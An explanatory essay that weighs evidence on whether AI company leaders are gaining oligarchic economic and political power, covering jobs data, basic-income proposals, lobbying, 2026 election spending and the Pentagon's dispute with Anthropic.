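AI has not caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, a tenth of a point lower than in October. According to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000. Over the year, hourly pay rose by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent. AI is one possible cause of the smaller labour force, along with retirement and lower immigration.

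Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because a struggling company may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so employers' stated reasons are a poor measure of what it can replace.

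Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. But construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend. Those jobs end when the data centres are built, and a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

The clearest effect is on young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The figure compares two groups of occupations and does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. If both groups started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 per cent gap would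 leave the more exposed group with about 89.

According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in 2025, although the team had tried to account for other economic shocks. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other American and British studies with similar results, in which the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and American interest rates had been rising since March, so AI may not explain all of the decline. But the gap has kept widening since, which makes a one-off shock a less likely explanation.

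Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over suffer most after losing a job, because finding another takes about five weeks longer. Goldman expects AI to displace one in 11 workers eventually. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) adds that companies have historically saved such layoffs for recessions. If they do so again, today's low unemployment is little evidence that workers will keep their jobs.

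Labour's share of income is a better guide to workers' bargaining power than the number of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.8 per cent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This is consistent with workers losing bargaining power, but most of the decline came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause.

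### Why elites shared power, and why they might stop

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explains how losing work could lead to losing power. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest. Workers could riot or stop the factories by striking. Owners also needed healthy workers who could read, so they had their own reasons to accept public schools and health care. Armies, too, depended on the size, health and skill of the population.

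AI would weaken each of these reasons. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor, so people moved into work that required thought. If AI and robots do both kinds of work, people may have no other work to move into, and a strike by people whose labor nobody needs doesn't hurt the owners. Revolt also becomes harder. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and had less unrest afterwards.

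Next, the state loses the means to pay for welfare. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and spends the profit on food, clothes and servants. The government taxes the sales, wages and profits. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, the government has no sales or wages to tax. The family also no longer deals with cooks, clerks or customers, and may stop feeling that it belongs to the same society. By this stage elites have no material reason to fund schools, pensions or a basic income, and the rest of the population could be "left for dead, or worse".

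Carvalho's path ends in abandonment, but he says it is not a conspiracy, since each step could be a short-sighted response to the one before. If he is right, the worst outcome in the oligarchy argument could happen even if the intent claim and the market claim were both false. If powerful AI turned out to be cheap and widely available, the winners would be whoever already had capital and connections, in any industry.

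Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. His paper, an essay rather than a mathematical model, makes several large assumptions. The first two are that AI and robots will do nearly all work more cheaply than people and will stay under their owners' control. A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a similar argument, thought such control was unlikely for any AI able to run the whole economy. The third assumption is that elites will follow their material interests and mostly agree with one another, although Carvalho notes that rival factions can use elections to share power. The last is that voters will fail to act while they still can.

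The example of pensioners casts doubt on the last assumption. Carvalho himself says that Social Security explains why poverty among old Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and that no government could safely end it. Most recipients do no paid work and could not strike, but they can vote, and he does not show that votes stop counting once the voters are no longer useful. The comparison is limited because pensioners are a minority whom working people support and expect to join, and no democracy has yet had to support a majority who don't work.

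Scholars also disagree about what democracy depends on. The political scientist Carles Boix argues that industrialisation helped bring about democracy by raising living standards as well as by changing the kind of work people did. If prosperity matters more than bargaining power, a society that AI made richer could stay democratic. Von Knebel (2026) is closer to Carvalho, and warns in *Tearing at the Seams?* that the unusual conditions that have sustained modern democracies may not last.

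### Whether owners would still need customers

One objection to Carvalho is that companies need customers. The economist Saint-Paul (2025) examines this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. In his model, people buy necessities first, then move up a list towards luxuries until their money runs out. A different owner controls the efficient way of making each product. When AI replaces all the skilled workers in the model, the middle class disappears and owners near the luxury end of the list lose their customers.

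Suppose each worker earns $90 from unskilled work, and every product sells for $10, of which $5 is profit. Each worker can buy nine products. If the government takes 20 per cent of profits and pays the money out equally as a basic income, each worker buys ten. The tax on those ten products is $10, which pays for the tenth. The owner who sells the tenth product used to sell nothing and now keeps $4 per customer, so he supports the basic income. The other nine owners oppose it because their profit per customer falls from $5 to $4.

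The outcome depends on who controls policy. If one maker of luxuries does, he chooses a tax just high enough for people to afford his product. If the government can't collect that much, he would rather restrict AI and keep the skilled workers as customers. But if policy goes to the highest bidder, the makers of necessities win. In the example, the tax reduces the owners' combined profit from $45 to $40 per worker, so those who lose from it can outbid the one who gains. Saint-Paul finds that when owners lobby over the tax in this way, the result is a tax of zero.

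So Carvalho is wrong to write that elites would have no incentive to pay for a basic income, because some of them would. But Saint-Paul's economy still needs unskilled labour, and his basic income only tops up a wage. In Carvalho's scenario, robots do the unskilled work too, and people could buy things only with money taken from the robots' owners. One owner might profit from customers who spend the other owners' money, but owners as a group can't get rich that way.

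### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse*, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Many countries with valuable natural resources have remained poor and badly governed, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its people much, so it gains little from educating them or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs some people to run its wells, offices and army.

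They suggest checking how much governments depend on taxes from AI companies. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its government revenue from taxes on companies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent from oil. If governments in rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies to anything like that extent, the curse would be taking effect. They also predict that employers will freeze entry-level hiring first and then lay off more senior staff. The Stanford payroll figures fit the first part of that prediction, but they don't show whether governments will lose interest in their citizens.

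The record of oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 in the same period. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Norway did better than either country, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil.

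This evidence supports a weaker claim than the essays make. Income that doesn't depend on citizens lets rulers neglect them but doesn't force them to. The countries most likely to earn large sums from AI include several old democracies, which start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well run as Norway, and surveillance and cheap drones could free rulers from the fear of revolt that helped people in Oman.

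### How much of the gain innovators keep

Many economists would object that innovators have never kept much of the value they create. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that they capture about 2.2 per cent of it. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses this figure to argue that consumers gain the most from innovation.

Nordhaus studied American business outside farming since the Second World War. Profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept what their inventions saved, but prices would fall instead if rivals quickly copied them. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain, and judged that this extra profit then fades by about 20 per cent a year. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society for ever, and that money a year from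 now is worth 9 per cent less than money today. The invention is then worth 100 / 0.09, or about $1,111, today. The innovator receives $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that, which is worth 7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, today. The innovator's share is therefore about 2.2 per cent of the invention's value to society.

He used the result to question the technology boom of the late 1990s. The rise in share prices made sense if the new companies could keep about 90 per cent of the value they created, far more than earlier innovators had kept. Investors in AI companies may also be overestimating how much of the value those companies will keep.

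AI fits the estimate well in one respect. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply, and open-weight models catch up within a year, so the profit from any one model probably fades faster than 20 per cent a year. But the estimate averages half a century of very different inventions, most of which raised demand for workers elsewhere. It also doesn't show how the other 97.8 per cent is divided. Much of the value of AI goes first to the companies that use it. If an insurer replaces its clerks with AI, its owners gain until competition forces prices down, and then its customers gain, but the clerks lose their salaries and benefit only from cheaper insurance.

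A small share can also be a fortune. If AI created $50 trillion of value over time, 2.2 per cent would be $1.1 trillion, shared by very few people. Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence against the claim that AI companies will keep all the gains, but it does little to answer worries about who will have power.

### Payments and power

Among the leaders of AI companies, Altman has paid for the most research on basic income. He gave $14 million towards a study by the non-profit OpenResearch, which paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. It compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent much of the money on basics such as food and rent. The study is good evidence that a modest payment does not make people idle. But the people in it could still find work, and the payments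 did not require higher taxes. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of federal spending.

In his 2021 essay Altman proposed that large companies hand over 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, and that landowners pay a similar tax. He thought this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power of a future model to use, sell or donate. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue could go to the government to redistribute. If Anthropic alone paid this, at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would raise about $2 billion a year, or roughly $7.50 for each American adult. Such a tax would matter only if AI revenue became many times larger.

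When the White House invited advice on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and faster construction of data centres. Anthropic's requests included better data on how AI affects the economy. Neither company asked for a basic income or a tax to pay for one. In October 2026 *Fortune* reported that Zuckerberg had told Meta's directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions. Jensen Huang, who would lose more to such a tax than most people, had said he was perfectly fine with it.

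Critics doubt that even a generous payment would be enough, because whoever grants it can take it away. People who live on a basic income could not defend it by withholding their work, as workers can defend their wages. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* warns that a society that waits until it is redundant "will bargain from weakness". OpenAI has already revised one promise to share its profits. Profits above the original cap on investors' returns were to go to the non-profit for the benefit of humanity, but the 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That stake may turn out to be worth more, but the public had no vote on the change.

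Alaska has tested the argument since 1982, when it began paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. So the critics are right that a payment can shrink. But no governor has been willing to abolish the dividend, because the people who receive it vote.

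The security of a basic income therefore depends on political rights that money alone doesn't provide. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, so that ordinary people would hold office whether or not the economy needed their work. Policy Circle points to Germany, where workers' representatives sit on company boards and have a say before managers automate workers' jobs. Owning shares would also be safer than receiving a payment, if people kept the shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and some of the buyers became oligarchs.

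## What AI leaders gain from political money and access

Political rights protect people less if a few rich people can buy public decisions. The argument's fifth premise is that AI's leaders do this by turning wealth, access and control of infrastructure into influence. To prove it in a particular case, a critic has to show that money went to a politician or cause, that the giver got to make their case to officials, that this changed an official's decision, and that the decision helped the giver's company. American law requires disclosure of much of the spending, but finding out what an official would have decided without it is far harder.

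There is good evidence that donating money helps people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the visitors were donors and the others only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the visitors in about 12 per cent of the offices that were told they were donors, and in 2 per cent of the others.

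Many accusations fail at the next step, which is showing that money or access changed a decision. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, says that AI companies' spending on the incoming Trump administration brought clear "returns" in policy (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). Altman, Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to the inauguration, and Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. But the Republican Party had already promised in July 2024, months before the gifts, to repeal that order.

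Donors often support politicians who already agree with them or who are going to win anyway, so a friendly vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation changed the vote. Spending can also understate influence, because a legislator who fears a rich committee may quietly drop a bill before the committee spends anything to oppose it.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent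 in the first half of the year, when Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million (digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

These are small sums for such companies. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The figures exclude most spending on advertising and public relations.

Many of the companies most wanted a federal law to override state rules on AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for a ten-year ban on such rules in 2025, while Anthropic opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the companies got much less than they had asked for.

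They did better in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. After companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before signing it, and the maximum fine for repeat offences fell from $30 million to $3 million. The changes clearly benefited AI developers, but Hochul also wanted the law to match California's and may have asked for some of them without the lobbying.

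### The 2026 midterms

AI-funded super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's total is more than $180 million because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. Some of that money was not spent on federal races. The widely quoted figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

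Most of the AI money came from two networks with opposing views on regulation. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

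Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

The table gives the results of some other races with AI money. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, except the higher figure for South Carolina, which comes from Stan.

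| Race | Spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
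| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules | Don Davis (Democrat) |
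| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts |

Political committees like to publish their win rates, which can be very misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, whose methods the AI groups have copied. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its win rate was therefore 91 per cent overall, but only 56 per cent in the competitive races, where money might have mattered. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

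The losses don't prove that the money was useless either. Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. A winner in a safe seat may still feel grateful to a donor. But the results are strong evidence that AI's leaders can't choose the legislature. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

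The industry's divisions matter as much as its losses. If every AI company wanted the same law, all $79 million of spending would support the same side. In New York the two networks spent about $23 million opposing each other, so voters heard both sides of the argument. That is some protection against rule by a united elite, though both networks were rich and neither had much reason to fund a candidate who wanted to break up AI companies.

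### Executives and investors in government

Musk is the critics' strongest example because he gave the money and then held office himself. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to elect Trump, and led DOGE from January to May 2025. When he started there, his companies faced 65 actual or possible actions by 11 federal agencies, according to a memo that Democratic staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee published that April. The staff estimated that these actions could cost the companies $2.37 billion or more. This was an opposition party's estimate of what Musk stood to gain if the agencies dropped the actions, and the memo did not show that they had done so.

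Musk had a direct interest in three government decisions, a position that conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent. In February 2025 the Justice Department dropped a lawsuit that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees. DOGE helped to gut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which would have supervised the payment service Musk was planning for X. Layoffs at the road-safety regulator included members of the small team that assesses self-driving cars, while the agency was investigating Tesla.

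The effect on his AI company is less clear. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts of the same size. The road-safety regulator kept investigating Tesla and opened another inquiry that October. Politics also hurt Musk. Tesla's deliveries fell 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 as many buyers turned against him. When he quarrelled with Trump in June, Trump threatened to cancel his government contracts. Congress then abolished the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars over Musk's objections. He and groups he funded had also spent more than $20 million on a candidate who lost a judicial election in Wisconsin that April by ten points.

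David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for selling more chips abroad and overriding state AI laws. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His policies could raise the value of such investments. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers after he sold some of his holdings. He had also held the same views before he took the job, so his case is better evidence that Trump chose an adviser with an investor's outlook than that anyone bought a policy.

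People also move the other way, as Dean Ball did when he went from the White House to OpenAI. In June 2025 the Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. All three companies sell to the military or hope to. The Army gets expertise it lacks, and the executives learn what it plans to buy.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

A draft bill lets outsiders compare what a company asked for with what it got. Anthropic had been promoting policy ideas since June 2026, and some congressional offices asked to see them as legislation. The company gave a draft to a few offices, and Politico published it on 16 October.

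The draft would have required independent evaluators to check leading developers' models. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law (50 casualties or $1 billion). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

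Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, which would give evaluators a reason to compete by being lenient. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm to a model's developer and users from blocking it, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft probably made dangerous models harder to stop than existing law did, because it would also prevent state courts from suspending them. Hashim grants that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including on security and on AI that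 automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino agreed to rewrite the part that overrode state laws, so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He promised only more discussion of the court's test and the thresholds for harm. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse and said the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

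Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text, that his staff had gone beyond their task, and that the wording on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Anthropic clearly had access, since lawmakers asked it for wording that would govern Anthropic itself. The draft would have given the company a large but mixed benefit. Anthropic would have had to submit to outside evaluation, but officials would have had to go to court to halt its models. A few months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models. Wanting protection from arbitrary orders is reasonable, but a company trying to weaken regulation would want the same protection. The draft changed no law. Critics could object to it only because someone leaked it, and a few days of public criticism made the company retreat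 on one of the main points.

### Whose preferences American policy follows

One bill can't show who usually wins. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the study people most often cite for the claim that the United States is an oligarchy. They checked whether the government adopted, within four years, each of 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups.

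The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page held the views of affluent people and interest groups constant, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference to the outcome.

The main statistical difficulty is that the two income groups usually agree, with a correlation of 0.78 between their views (1 would be perfect agreement). When views are this closely correlated, a regression can easily attribute to one group influence that belongs to both. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulated data that the method could greatly underestimate the influence of the middle group. The full model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

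Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the rich got their way in 53 per cent of them. In a sample that small, a result at least three points away from 50 per cent would be quite common even if each side had an even chance. Peter Enns (2015) argued that policy can look much the same whichever group politicians follow, because the two groups tend to rank proposals in a similar order. Gilens replied that people who get what they want only when the affluent agree have "democracy by coincidence", which would fail them whenever their interests diverged from those of the affluent.

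That reply is fair, and interests could diverge sharply on AI. But the study is weak evidence about AI's leaders. The affluent people in it had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they were far less wealthy than someone like Zuckerberg. Its data also end long before 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies unlimited independent political spending.

### Billionaires and democratic decline

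The economist Wim Naudé argues that technology fortunes erode democracy through control of platforms, surveillance and news, and that the erosion then produces more billionaires. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) combines Forbes's lists of billionaires with data on income and several indices of democracy. It counts 2,781 billionaires in 2024, five times as many as at the start of the century, and finds that the share from digital technology rose from 3 to more than 13 per cent. Over the past decade, the average democracy score of the ten countries with the most billionaires fell as the number of billionaires rose.

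A correlation between two trends can't establish this, because anything that rose steadily over those years, such as the number of smartphones, would also correlate with democratic decline. Naudé weights the average by population, and China and India have about three-quarters of the people in his ten countries, so the average is weak evidence about the West. He also selects countries for having many billionaires, which leaves out places such as Hungary, where democracy declined with very few billionaires.

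Naudé reports that Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. He suggests that their fortunes are older and come from industry, finance and retail, whereas digital wealth gives its owners more complete tools of control. Russia, also among his ten countries, is a problem for this explanation because its democracy declined far more than America's, yet its great fortunes came mainly from oil, gas and metals. Naudé's mechanism may be real in the United States, but showing that would require evidence about particular decisions.

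### Chips and foreign policy

At the G7 summit in June 2026, government leaders met with technology executives. Altman and Hassabis sat on either side of Trump, and Amodei sat next to President Macron of France. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman opens his essay *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (2026) with this scene. He argues that foreign-policy experts have overlooked oligarchy, and that concentrated wealth threatens a democracy from the inside and distorts its dealings with the world in ways that can corrupt democratic societies at home and abroad.

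Governments have good reasons to consult the people who build AI, so a seat at a summit shows only that they have access. Nvidia's sales to China are a better test of whether access changes policy. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. Within days the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. In July Huang met Trump again, and the government reversed the restriction. In December Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

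Huang's access probably helped change those decisions, which many security experts opposed. If so, this is the kind of distortion Sitaraman fears, because one company's sales influenced how the United States treated its main rival. But Sacks and other officials also argued that China would be easier to manage if it depended on American chips, and Amodei was lobbying just as publicly against the sales. Nvidia also did not get the full benefit. Trump demanded 15 per cent of H20 revenue and 25 per cent of H200 revenue, and Nvidia sold very few H20s because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

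## Whether governments can overrule AI firms

The strongest reply to the political claim is that states still make the law, command the armed forces and buy a great deal of AI. An executive with access to a president can still lose a dispute with him. The open conflicts of 2026 are the best test so far of the argument's sixth premise, that voters, courts and governments cannot stop AI's leaders.

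### Conscription or capture

In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that governments conscript technology firms into national strategy. For decades, many scholars believed that globalisation had produced a "transnational capitalist class", whose members did business everywhere and owed little to any one country. Taggart and Schindler think the rivalry between the United States and China has taken away much of that freedom. Some firms, such as Apple, try to keep their access to both markets. Others seek public money. Intel, which was struggling, embraced the subsidies in President Biden's CHIPS Act, while OpenAI, Palantir and SpaceX seek military work. They write that recent events show the technology oligarchs are "anything but independent from the US state".

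Atal's view, by contrast, is that oligarchs capture the state, partly by spending their fortunes on bringing friendly governments to power.

When a firm and a government disagree, Taggart and Schindler's view predicts that the firm will give in or suffer for refusing, and that its rivals will hurry to take its place. Atal's view predicts that officials will back down, or will never object because the firm's allies already run the government. Since a captured government has little reason to quarrel with a firm in public, open conflicts will tend to favour Taggart and Schindler, and a fair test also has to include quieter decisions, such as the reversals on Nvidia's sales to China. It counts in Taggart and Schindler's favour that they published in December 2025, before the American disputes of 2026, so they could not have fitted their thesis to those disputes.

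### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

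On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the armed forces, or treat it as essential to them by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the destiny of the armed forces.

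Critics of AI's leaders make the same complaint, and it has some merit, because a supplier should not choose an army's missions. But declining to sell something gives a company much less power than deciding what an army may do. Anthropic had not tried to stop anyone else from supplying the Pentagon, and it had offered to help with the move to another company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government's whole written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo, and the government had since abandoned the memo's main concern, that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author had emailed Amodei about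 a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the third judge, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

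The courts differed over what counts as a risk. Lin applied a law against sabotage by an "adversary" and saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything. At the Washington hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that a model could count as a risk if it was unpredictable and the government distrusted its maker. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, so unpredictability can't be the whole reason, and the rest must be distrust of Anthropic.

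Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case for distrust. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves every contractor less sure of what might get it excluded.

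On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still going in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but stop it from imposing the wider ban on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business.

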